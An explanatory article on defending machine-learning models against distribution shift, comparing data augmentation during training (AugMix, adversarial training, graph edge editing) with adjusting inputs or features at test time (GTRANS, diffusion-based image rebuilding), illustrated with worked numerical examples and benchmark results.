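# Adjusting features at test time or augmenting data in training: two defences against distribution shift

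## What goes wrong when test data differ from training data, and where can it be repaired?

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples, called training data, and people then use it on new inputs, called test data. Most training methods assume that both come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of input appear in the same proportions with the same labels. A distribution shift is any departure from that assumption. When a hospital buys a different scanner or a wildlife camera moves to a new site, a model that did well on data held back from its training set can start to make more mistakes.

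Engineers have two broad defences. In training-time augmentation, they blur, recolour or otherwise alter copies of the training examples and train on those as well, so that the model tolerates such changes later. In test-time feature adjustment, they leave the learned weights alone and correct the inputs, or the numbers the model computes from them, as test data arrive. The trained model before any such correction is called the source model.

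### A classifier in fog

Suppose a classifier that sorts photographs of vehicles into buses and lorries was trained only on photographs taken on clear days. For simplicity, suppose it reduces each photograph to a single number, or feature, which measures how much sharply outlined window the vehicle has. Buses score about 8 and lorries about 2. Training puts the decision boundary, the value at which the answer flips, at 5.

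Fog lowers contrast. If this halves every score, buses move to 4 and lorries to 1. All of them now lie below the boundary of 5, so the classifier outputs "lorry" for every vehicle, and its accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each drops from nearly 100% to 50%. A boundary at 2.5 would still separate the two classes cleanly, so the classifier fails only because the features have shifted while its boundary has stayed at 5.

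One could repair this by doubling each score before it reaches the boundary, or by moving the boundary to 2.5. The makers could also have trained on both clear and artificially fogged photographs, which would have put the boundary somewhere between 2 and 4, where it works in both kinds of weather. None of these repairs helps if the fog is so thick that the windows vanish and both classes score near 0, and doubling a score also doubles any noise in it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a vision model trained on daytime images is deployed at night and the features tied to brightness and contrast shift.

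### Inputs, class proportions, and the relation between input and label

Here x is an input, y is its label, and p and q denote probability in the training and test data respectively. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and the common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) in training to q(x) at test time, while p(y|x), the relation from input to label, stays the same. For example, foggy photographs may become common, but a bus in fog is still labelled a bus. The classical repair is to retrain with each training example weighted by q(x)/p(x), so that examples resembling the test data count for more. This works only if the training set contains such examples. The bus classifier's training set has no foggy photographs, so there are none to weight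 more heavily.

In label shift, the class proportions p(y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, it flags 5% of patients. An outbreak would explain this, since it makes infected lungs more common without changing how they look.

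Their repair starts from the classifier's error rates, which can be measured on labelled data from the training period and do not change under label shift. Suppose the classifier flags 60% of patients who have pneumonia and 0.04% of those who do not. If r is January's true rate of pneumonia, then 0.6r + 0.0004(1 − r) = 0.05, which gives r of about 8.3% without labelling any January X-rays. Retraining can then weight each example by q(y)/p(y), so that each pneumonia case counts about 83 times. The method requires training data that contain every class and a classifier that can tell the classes apart to some degree. Otherwise the equations have no unique solution.

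Adjusting features would be the wrong repair for label shift, because each class's features are still where they were in training. If the bus classifier is used in clear weather on a motorway where nine vehicles in ten are lorries, the mean score falls from 5 to 2.6. A correction that returned the mean to 5 would raise every lorry's score from 2 to 4.4, close to the boundary. Methods that re-estimate batch statistics (the mean and variance of features over a group of test inputs, used to normalise them) risk making this mistake.

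The relation between input and label can also change, which is called concept shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, whose definition moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so the same patient with the same measurements may now get a different label. This change cannot be detected from unlabelled data, because the inputs look the same, so repairing it requires new labels or knowledge of the new rule. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), reweighting or aligning the data can often correct part of a covariate or label shift, because something in the process that generates the data has stayed the same, but neither is guaranteed to work once p(y|x) has changed. Lipton and colleagues note that correction without labels is impossible unless one assumes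 something about what the training and test data still have in common.

The type of shift can depend on which features are measured. In terms of pixels, fog is a covariate shift. In terms of the window score, it changes the relation between feature and label, since a score of 4 used to indicate a lorry and now indicates a bus. Butler and colleagues describe a plausible hypothetical hospital case with this structure. A sepsis model loses accuracy at a new site, and investigators notice that the input distribution has changed and try reweighting, which helps little. The cause turns out to be different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient, so the remedy is to recalibrate the readings.

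Doubling the foggy scores is a recalibration of this sort. Much of test-time feature adjustment works the same way, undoing the change in the measurement so that the old boundary applies again. This works only to the extent that the measurement is what changed, and Butler and colleagues consider shifts that mix several changes the usual case in healthcare. Research on test-time methods has a narrower focus. In *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a survey of more than 400 papers, Xiao and Snoek (2024) found that the large majority address covariate shift.

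### Features, hidden states and message passing

A neural network computes its features in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list to the next layer. The input values, such as the pixels of a photograph, are features, and so are the lists computed inside the network, which are also called hidden states or embeddings. A list of 500 numbers is a point in a 500-dimensional space. A well-trained network places inputs of the same class near each other in that space, so that its last layer, the classifier, can separate the classes with simple boundaries.

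A disturbance in the pixels therefore travels through every layer, and one can try to correct it at any of them. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that the right layer depends on the shift. Image corruption disturbs local patterns of pixels but leaves the larger structure of the image intact, so the early layers need the repair. If someone renumbers the classes, so that class 0 becomes class 9 and so on, the features still work and only the last layer needs to change. Their argument concerns retuning weights, mostly with a small set of labelled examples from the new distribution, so it applies to adjusting hidden states only by analogy.

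Graph neural networks add a complication because their examples are linked. A graph consists of nodes, such as the accounts in a social network, joined by edges, and each node has features. Message passing, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes as neighbourhood aggregation, replaces each node's features with a combination of its own and its neighbours'. *Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) sets out general forms in which neural networks compute the messages. *FRGNN* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simple one, the weighted sum hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ, where j runs over node i and its neighbours, xⱼ is a node's features and aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge. Suppose nodes A, B and C have the single features 1, 4 and 7, with edges joining A to B and B to C, and each node takes the plain average of itself and its neighbours. One round gives 2.5 for A, 4 for B and 5.5 for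 C. If A's feature is 10 instead of 1, the first round gives 7 for both A and B, while C, which has no edge to A, stays at 5.5. A second round carries the change to C, which ends at 6.25 instead of 4.75. Editing one node therefore changes the embeddings of the others without changing the learned weights. *FRGNN* uses this effect to reduce a shift in which test nodes, after message passing, lie far from the training nodes of their own class.

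### Where to intervene

The fog example includes most of the options. The table lists them in the order data flow, from training to the final answer, except for the weights, which come last because they are spread throughout the model.

| Place | What changes | In the fog example | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns | Add artificially fogged photographs and train on them | Training-time augmentation |
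| Test input | The input, before it enters the model | Remove the haze from each photograph | Test-time feature adjustment |
| Hidden features | Numbers computed inside the model | Double the window score | Test-time feature adjustment |
| Final classifier | The boundary between classes | Move the boundary from 5 to 2.5 | Test-time adaptation, but not feature adjustment |
| Weights | Learned numbers in some or all layers | Retune the layers until foggy buses score 8 again | Test-time adaptation, but not feature adjustment |

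Test-time adaptation methods use unlabelled test data at inference to improve predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines them broadly enough to include changes to either the model or the input data, so feature adjustment qualifies. Many of the best-known methods, however, update the model's weights. Entropy minimisation, a common one, adjusts part of the network so that its predictions on the test data become more confident. If the model is confident but wrong on shifted data, the update reinforces the error.

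Some methods are hard to classify as either adjusting features or changing the decision boundary. Re-estimating batch statistics counts as feature adjustment because it changes how a layer normalises its features but leaves the learned weights unchanged. Methods that use class prototypes, which are reference vectors that each represent a class, can do either. A method that pulls a test feature towards a prototype adjusts the feature, whereas one that discards the trained classifier and assigns each input to the nearest prototype changes the boundary. Methods that keep the weights fixed may still need another network to be trained. Xiao and Snoek point out that moving test inputs or features back towards the training distribution usually requires a generative model, a separate network that has learned what the training data look like.

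Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, note that changing the input works even without access to the model's parameters, but restoring an image step by step takes time and may remove detail that the task depends on. Updating all the weights can correct the widest range of errors, but it can also erase what the model learned in training. The survey recommends the smallest change that captures the expected shift.

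Methods also differ in how much test data they use before making predictions. Liang and colleagues distinguish methods that use the whole test set from those that adapt to each small batch separately, and from those that process a stream and keep the adaptations made on earlier data. A correction based on an average needs a group of inputs, preferably from the same conditions, while one that cleans a single photograph needs only that photograph. Test-time augmentation, despite its name, differs from both defences described here. It makes several altered copies of a test image, such as crops at different scales, and averages the model's predictions over them, without explicitly modelling the shift.

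### Benchmarks

Researchers compare these methods on a few shared datasets. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, at five levels of severity to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Both datasets are meant for testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions, because the test results would then reveal little about how a model handles corruptions nobody foresaw. The datasets measure average performance under ordinary damage, not performance against an attacker who picks the worst alteration for a particular model.

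Other benchmarks use data that already differ, rather than creating the shift with a filter. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, which holds 9,991 images of seven classes in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers usually train a model on three styles and test it on the fourth. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gathered ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data or photographs from new camera traps.

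Koh and colleagues would not put PACS in the same class as WILDS, their own collection, although surveys often list the two together. They consider a shift from cartoons to photographs, as in PACS, a useful laboratory test that does not generally reflect the shifts that occur in deployment, and they warn that robustness to synthetic shifts may not transfer to real ones.

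## What can training-time augmentation prepare a model for?

Ordinary training searches for the weights that give the smallest average loss on the training examples, where the loss L is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Augmented training does the same over altered copies of those examples. Write f(x; θ) for the prediction of a model with weights θ, and t for an alteration drawn at random from a chosen set, such as small rotations or artificial fog. Training then minimises

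(1/n) Σᵢ Eₜ L(f(t(xᵢ); θ), yᵢ),

where Eₜ is the average over alterations and the label yᵢ stays the same however the input changes. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) describes this as "teaching invariance to the model". The choice of alterations is therefore an assumption about the task. Whoever adds fog to the set assumes that fog never turns a bus into a lorry, and a bad choice puts wrong labels into the training data. Swapping the colours of a bird photograph, for example, can produce a different species.

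The set of alterations is often too large to average over exactly, so most training programs draw a few new ones at each step. *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees* (2026) studies whether a single random sample of alterations, drawn before training starts, can replace these repeated draws. The two procedures can produce different models, and *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) found sizeable differences between them even for linear models.

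### An illustration with two features

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bus classifier now has two features, the window score and a score for the vehicle's outline. Buses average +1 on each and lorries average −1. Within each class, the two scores are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The two classes are equally common.

The best linear classifier weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance. Here the two weights are equal, so the classifier adds the scores and answers "bus" if the sum is positive. It misclassifies 7.9% of clean test data. Adding random noise of variance 3 to the window score during training raises that score's variance from 1 to 4 and lowers its weight relative to the outline from 1 to 0.25.

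Suppose glare then raises every window score by 2 at test time. The average lorry's total under the original classifier moves from −2 to 0, which is on the boundary, so the classifier labels half the lorries as buses. The augmented classifier multiplies this shift by 0.25, so its total rises by only 0.5.

| Test condition | Error without augmentation | Error with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 7.9% | 11.3% |
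| Window score rises by 2 | 25.1% | 13.9% |
| Outline score rises by 2 | 25.1% | 38.4% |
| Window score rises by 2, and there is no outline score | 42.1% | 42.1% |

The training noise averaged zero, so the training data never included a constant shift of 2. The classifier still handled the shift better because the noise and the shift affect the same feature, the window score. However, it did worse on clean data, where the window score was useful, and became more sensitive to changes in the outline, which it now relies on. Without an outline score, augmentation would not help, because noise around the two class means leaves the best boundary at 0.

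Real networks have many more features they can use when others fail, but the number is still limited. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) measured how many features remain reliable under noise and fog, and found fewer of them in the deeper layers.

A classical result shows that, with a squared-error loss, the noise in this example adds σ²w² to the average loss, where σ² is the variance of the noise and w is the feature's weight. This is the penalty used in ridge, or Tikhonov, regularisation. Lin and colleagues extended the analysis to other alterations of linear models, such as masking random parts of the input. They found that augmentation makes the model less sensitive to random variation in the training sample but can also bias it. The bias does most harm in regression with more parameters than examples. It often matters less in classification, because a distorted score still gives the right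 class if it stays on the correct side of the boundary.

### AugMix

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential method for images. It makes three copies of a training image and passes each through a chain of one to three randomly chosen operations of random strength, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels. It then averages the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that sum to 1, and blends this average with the original image in a random proportion. Long chains alone can make an image unrecognisable, but the blending keeps the result close to the original while still allowing great variety.

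The program makes two such blends per image and adds a consistency term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, to the loss. It averages the model's predictions for the original and the two blends, then measures how far each prediction lies from that average. If the model gives "bus" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the three versions, the term is about 0.14, and it is zero if all three predictions agree. AugMix departs from the plain objective above by applying the label only to the original image. The blends influence training through the consistency term.

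Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10-C, using a Wide ResNet. Standard training gave an error of 26.9%. Random chains cut this to 17.0%, and blending them cut it to 13.1%. The full method, with the consistency term, reached 11.2%. Unlike in the two-feature illustration, error on clean images did not rise, and on ImageNet it fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. This is probably because a large network also learns accidental patterns in its training set, and discouraging it from using them can help on both clean and corrupted images.

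### Gains depend on likeness to the test corruption

Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that overlaps with the benchmark's corruptions, including blur, noise and changes of contrast, so that the corruptions would be new to the model. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution is not enough. They trained models with various augmentations, none of which contained motion blur, and tested them on motion-blurred images. Colour operations did not help at all, but geometric operations helped a great deal, because several shifted copies of an image, laid over one another, look like a blur.

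To measure how similar an augmentation is to a corruption, they described each by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a normally trained network. They then took the distance from a corruption to the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. The closest one matters more than the average because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture.

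Mintun and colleagues trained a separate model with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Because they chose the operations, this result is stronger evidence than a comparison of published methods, which differ in many other ways. However, distance predicted error poorly for some corruptions, such as changes in brightness.

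They then built a second benchmark from corruptions very different from the usual ones, and set the severity so that a normally trained model would perform about equally well on both benchmarks. Patch Gaussian, in the table, adds noise to random square patches of an image.

| Training method | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions of CIFAR-10 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet |
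|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.0% | 27.1% | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.3% | 56.6% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian improve results on ImageNet-C by nearly the same amount, 8.9 and 8.8 points. On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix's improvement falls to 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian's to 1.1. Several robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so the new corruptions are not simply harder. Broad mixtures of operations seem to generalize better because they are more likely to include something that resembles a new corruption.

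Later methods have raised the scores without removing this dependence. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, added artificially generated images to the training set and repainted many images in the textures of paintings, so that shape became a more reliable clue than texture. They also applied simple random operations. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 49.3% on the usual corruptions and from 31.0% to 44.7% on dissimilar ones. The gain on dissimilar corruptions was a little over half the gain on the usual ones, compared with about a quarter for AugMix in the same experiments. Repainting made each pass through the training data take 2.6 to 2.7 times as long. More augmentation did not always help, since two popular methods that mix pairs of training images made the results worse.

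Another approach is to learn the alteration from data. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares AugMix with models trained to imitate the effect of weather on pictures of traffic signs. Such a model can produce more realistic snow than a hand-written filter, but its makers must know that they need to prepare for snow.

### Training on the worst case

Random sampling may rarely produce the alterations that a model handles worst. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) keeps AugMix's random operations but no longer chooses the blending weights at random. It runs the model on a blend, calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights to increase the loss. It then trains the model on the resulting image together with the original.

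This made the training images so varied that the method at first gave only a small improvement over AugMix. Wang and colleagues therefore changed how the network normalises its features. It uses separate batch statistics for clean and altered images, and it normalises half of the features with statistics calculated from each image alone. The full method beat the previous best result by 3.03 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C but by only 0.71 on ImageNet-C. Training on ImageNet took about 1.5 times as long as with AugMix.

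Adversarial training takes the same idea further. It drops the list of operations and allows any change δ to the input, provided that its size stays within a limit ε. The average over alterations becomes a maximum:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ max L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ), with the maximum taken over all δ of size at most ε.

Finding the exact maximum loss is impractical for a deep network, so the usual method approximates it. It changes the pixels in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and trims the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. After these steps, it updates the weights. The goal is high robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered within a set limit.

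In the two-feature illustration, an attacker who can move the window score by 0.75 can bring the score's class means from ±1 to ±0.25. The best weight for that feature is then 0.25, the same as under the random noise. If the attacker can move the score by 1 or more, the best weight is zero, and the clean error rises to 15.9%. Protecting a model against the worst case can thus require it to ignore a feature that is informative on nearly all ordinary inputs.

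Deep networks have shown a similar loss of clean accuracy. Across four networks, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an average error of 17.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images after adversarial training, against 5.4% after standard training. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training lowered the error only from 29.0% to 27.2%, while AugMix reached 12.5%. Adversarial training did make predictions much steadier under small gradual changes, which are closer to what it trains for. It also tends to take about ten times as long as ordinary training, because each update requires a new search for a damaging change. The loss of clean accuracy may not be inevitable, since Wang and colleagues cite work in which separate batch statistics for clean and attacked images let adversarial training improve both kinds of accuracy.

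### Augmenting a graph

People can see that a rotated image of a bus still shows a bus. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Metropolis-Hastings Data Augmentation for Graph Neural Networks* that with graphs, even a human may be unable to tell whether an altered example still belongs to its class. Message passing also spreads the effects of an edit, most of all when the edit removes a well-connected node. The simplest method, DropEdge, removes a random fraction of the edges before each pass through the data.

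*Data Augmentation for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces GAUG, which instead chooses which edges to change. It trains a second network to estimate the probability of an edge between every pair of nodes. Since linked nodes often share a class, the likely edges tend to join nodes of the same class. One version, GAUG-M, adds the most probable missing edges and removes the least probable existing ones. It goes beyond training-time augmentation because it uses the edited graph for inference as well as training.

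The other version, GAUG-O, edits the graph only during training. It mixes the estimated edge probabilities M with the original graph A, where an edge is 1 and a missing edge is 0, to get P = αM + (1 − α)A. It then samples a new graph from P at each step. With α = 0.3, an existing edge with M = 0.2 is kept with probability 0.76, and a missing edge with M = 0.9 is added with probability 0.27.

On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, GAUG-O raised the accuracy of a standard graph network from 81.6% to 83.6%, and GAUG-M raised it to 83.5%. On Flickr, a social network, the gains were 1.0 point with GAUG-O and 7.0 points with GAUG-M. These experiments measure how well a model generalises from few labels (140 of Cora's 2,708 nodes), and neither dataset includes a deliberate distribution shift.

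Park and colleagues focused on the strength of the edits. Removing the same number of edges can have very different effects, so their method, MH-Aug, measures an edit by counting the messages that reach a node through its neighbourhood. In their example, a node receives 15 messages. Cutting distant edges leaves 13, a proportional change of 0.13, while cutting the same number of nearby edges leaves 6, a change of 0.6. The user sets a desired average change μ, and MH-Aug favours graphs in which each node's change Δᵢ is close to μ, using the factor exp(−(Δᵢ − μ)²/2σᵢ²) for each node. The permitted spread σᵢ depends on how uncertain the model is about that node.

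Sampling directly from this distribution is too hard, so MH-Aug generates a random candidate graph and compares it with the current one. If proposals are equally likely in both directions and the candidate is 0.4 times as probable as the current graph, the program accepts it with probability 0.4. Over many rounds, the accepted graphs follow the desired distribution. MH-Aug can only remove edges and nodes, not add them. It improved accuracy by about 1.5 points on average over five datasets and three networks. Adding loss terms that also use unlabelled nodes raised the gain to about 3.2 points, so more than half of the full method's gain depends on those terms.

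### Negative augmentation

Editing a graph can itself create a distribution shift, because the model trains on edited graphs and is then tested on the original. Wu, Lin and colleagues, in *Knowledge Distillation Improves Graph Structure Augmentation for Graph Neural Networks*, call the resulting loss of accuracy negative augmentation. In their example, a node in a graph called Wisconsin has one neighbour of its own class and three of another. During training, the augmentation replaced those three with neighbours of the node's own class. Suppose, for simplicity, that nodes of its class have the feature +1, the others have −1, and message passing takes a plain average that includes the node itself. The node's average is then +1 in training but −0.2 at test time, so the model may choose the wrong class.

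The danger is greatest in heterophilic graphs, where most edges join nodes of different classes. Wu and colleagues tested three network designs on six such graphs. GAUG did worse than no augmentation in 17 of the 18 combinations, while DropEdge, which removes edges at random, helped in all 18. Most of GAUG's losses are small compared with the variation between runs, so their consistency is better evidence than any single result.

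Their remedy, KDGA, trains the model on both graphs at once. A teacher makes predictions from the edited graph and a student from the original. The two share all their message-passing layers but have separate final classifiers. The student learns from the labels and also learns to match the teacher's predictions for each node and for the neighbours that the node has in both graphs. Only the student is used at test time. With a standard graph network on Wisconsin, accuracy was 59.8% without augmentation, 57.5% with GAUG and 65.0% with GAUG and KDGA. Sharing the layers improved accuracy on Squirrel, another heterophilic graph, where the student reached 46.9% with shared layers and 40.5% without, using a different edge-editing method.

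Wu and colleagues measure the shift by homophily, the fraction of edges that join nodes of the same class. That measure may be too crude. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) cites a later study that found no significant correlation between the homophily of learned graphs and a model's accuracy on them. The finding doesn't dispute KDGA's gains, but it weakens the case for using homophily to judge which edits are safe. A more recent method, *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), does the reverse of KDGA by building the teacher's behaviour into the edited graph rather than into a student that works on the original graph.

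## Why change the input at inference instead of retraining?

Augmentation works best when the people who train a model can roughly foresee its test data. If they guess wrong, they can retrain once the new data arrive, or keep the model and alter each input until it resembles the training data. *Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2022) argues for altering the input in image recognition, and *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2022) does so for graphs.

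### The case for leaving the weights alone

Users often can't retrain a model because they have no access to its weights. Companies offer many of the strongest models only through an online interface. In *Adapting in the Dark*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) study a customer who can send an image and receive a list of class probabilities, but knows nothing else about the model. This customer can change only the image or the answer, and changing the answer achieved little in their tests on ImageNet-C. LAME, which revises the model's predictions, lowered average accuracy from 55.5% to 54.1%.

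Someone who has a model's weights may still not have access to its training data. *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fraud detector used in a new region with different transaction patterns, where privacy rules may bar access to the original records. Its other example is a particle detector that may have to adapt on a small built-in computer.

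Retraining can also take too much time and memory. Jin and colleagues compared their method, GTRANS, with EERM, a training method designed for shifted graphs. On Elliptic, a network of financial transactions, EERM took 608 seconds and 12.8 gigabytes of memory, while GTRANS took 0.6 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes. GTRANS has to run again for every test graph, whereas EERM trains only once, but Elliptic has only 33 test graphs.

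Finally, if a program corrects each input separately and leaves the weights fixed, a bad correction affects only one prediction. A method that keeps updating the weights carries each mistake forward to later inputs. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Tent, the best-known method based on entropy minimisation, raised average accuracy from 55.5% to 59.6% but lowered accuracy on foggy images from 65.7% to 2.2%.

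### What it costs

Correcting the input slows inference because the correction has to be computed again for each image, whereas a weight update made on one batch helps with every later batch. Many input-correction methods also need a separate generative model, and others need a suitable batch or even labelled examples.

The hardest problem is that without labels, no one can be certain that a change was an improvement, so a learned correction can drift in a way that a fixed model cannot. For example, a customer who cannot see inside a model can search by trial and error for a faint pattern that makes its predictions more confident when added to every image. A standard version of this search needs 28 queries per image. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on low-contrast images, accuracy fell from 32.6% to 4.1%, because the pattern damaged the images and made the model confident in wrong predictions.

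### GTRANS: editing a graph

GTRANS starts with a trained graph network and a test graph, which consists of node features and, as in GAUG, a table of 1s and 0s for the edges. It uses gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network's weights, to find numbers to add to the features and edges to flip. At each step, it calculates how a loss would change with each feature and each edge, then adjusts them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Five or ten steps were enough in the experiments on distribution shift.

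Jin and colleagues put no limit on changes to features, but they limited edge changes to between 0.5% and 5% of the graph's edges in their experiments. The edge table for a graph of N nodes has N² entries, too many to search, so GTRANS considers only existing edges and can remove edges but not add them.

During the search, each edge has a removal score between 0 and 1. Suppose three edges have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the budget is 1.2. The scores add up to 1.8, so the program subtracts 0.2 from each, leaving 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. At the end it treats the scores as probabilities of removal, draws several graphs and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

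The true loss depends on labels that nobody has, so GTRANS uses a substitute, called a surrogate loss. For each node it compares three embeddings from the network's second-last layer: z from the current graph, ẑ from a copy that has lost half its edges at random, and z̃ from a copy in which the nodes have swapped features at random. It then minimises

Σᵢ [cos(z̃ᵢ, zᵢ) − cos(ẑᵢ, zᵢ)],

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If a node's similarity is 0.3 to the shuffled copy and 0.8 to the thinned copy, it contributes −0.5. An edit that changes these to 0.1 and 0.9 lowers the contribution to −0.8. Jin and colleagues show that, under assumptions such as balanced classes, matching the thinned copy draws nodes of the same class together. On its own, that term would reach its minimum if every node had the same embedding,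 and the shuffled copy is there to prevent this.

They also prove that a small enough step down a surrogate loss lowers the true loss if the correlation ρ between the two losses' gradients is positive. For example, if the true gradient is (1, 0), a surrogate gradient of (0.6, 0.8) gives ρ = 0.6 and helps, while (−0.6, 0.8) gives ρ = −0.6 and does harm. The theorem is a guide to what makes a good surrogate loss, but users can't use it to check whether a particular edit is safe, because calculating ρ requires the missing labels.

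The choice of loss affects the results. Jin and colleagues tried replacing their loss with one that draws linked nodes together. On OGB-Arxiv, a citation network, this raised the score from the unadjusted model's 38.6% to 44.9%, a larger gain than with their own loss. On Elliptic, it lowered the score from the unadjusted model's 50.9% to 49.3%.

### Results by kind of shift

The table gives results for a standard graph network. The scores are accuracies except on Elliptic and Twitch-E, which use other measures on the same scale.

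| Shift | Dataset | No adjustment | Tent | GTRANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial change to features | Cora | 91.6 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Artificial change to features | Amazon-Photo | 93.8 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| New domain | Twitch-E | 59.9 | 59.5 | 60.4 |
| New domain | FB-100 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 54.3 |
| Later period | Elliptic | 50.9 | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| Later period | OGB-Arxiv | 38.6 | 39.3 | 41.6 |

GTRANS helped most when the test data came from a later period and hardly at all when they came from a new domain, such as another university's social network. It beat Tent in 15 of 18 comparisons across the three network designs on which Tent can run, but Tent adjusts only the parameters of the normalisation layers, so these results partly compare a narrow method with a broad one. In a fairer test, Jin and colleagues used their own loss to adjust either the graph or the model's weights, and the two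 approaches did about equally well under distribution shift.

Editing the data did better when some of it was corrupt. Jin and colleagues explain this with two nodes whose features are 0.45 and 0.53 after averaging with their neighbours'. An attacker adds one false edge, and both averages become 0.45. No setting of the weights can then give the two nodes different labels, but removing the edge makes their averages differ again. This proves that a good edit exists, but not that a loss computed without labels will find it.

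To test this, they gave random features to 30% of the test nodes in Cora, which cut accuracy to 36.4%. GTRANS raised it to 67.3%. But the training nodes were in the same graph, and the method also used their labels. Accuracy reached only 48.7% with the surrogate loss alone, compared with 66.8% with the training labels alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from labels that would not be available for a new graph.

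The surrogate loss did better against false edges. After a standard attack program altered 20% of the edges in OGB-Arxiv, accuracy was 29.1%. The surrogate loss alone raised it to 55.3%, and adding the training labels raised it to 63.4%. This required increasing the budget to 30% of the edges. The full method removed 77% of the false edges, but it also removed about a fifth of the genuine ones.

GTRANS produces an ordinary graph, so other models can use it. In a test with random features, a graph edited for one network raised another network's accuracy from 21.2% to 64.5%.

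Hsu and colleagues object that GTRANS treats the symptoms of a shift, since its loss depends on a rule of thumb about which random alterations leave a node's class intact. Their method, TSA, corrects a specific change in the connections. If 60% of the neighbours of a class belonged to that same class in training but only 30% do at test time, TSA doubles the weight of messages from same-class neighbours. It has to guess the test labels to measure this change, so it reweights only edges between nodes with confident predictions. It also adjusts the decision boundary, and needs a record of the neighbour proportions from training. On real datasets, it improved on earlier test-time methods for graphs by an average of 10%. *From Noisy to Native* (2025) instead uses a large language model to restore the test graph. FRGNN also edits node features, but inserts ready-made embeddings that represent each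 class.

### DDA: rebuilding an image

In diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), Gao and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. They train this model on the same images as the classifier and then freeze both.

DDA first adds noise to the test image. It replaces each pixel value x with √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where ε is random noise with variance 1 and a falls towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. Suppose a = 0.25 and a corruption has changed a pixel by 0.2. In the noisy image, that change shrinks to 0.1, and the added noise, with a standard deviation of 0.87, largely hides it. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Because it was trained only on training images, it fills in detail typical of them.

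The noise also hides details of the object. Too much noise may cause the model to rebuild a different object, while too little leaves the corruption in place. DDA therefore guides the reconstruction. After each step, it estimates the finished image, blurs both this estimate and the original input by shrinking and re-enlarging them, and slightly adjusts the reconstruction to make the two blurred versions more alike. This preserves the overall layout while letting the diffusion model replace fine detail.

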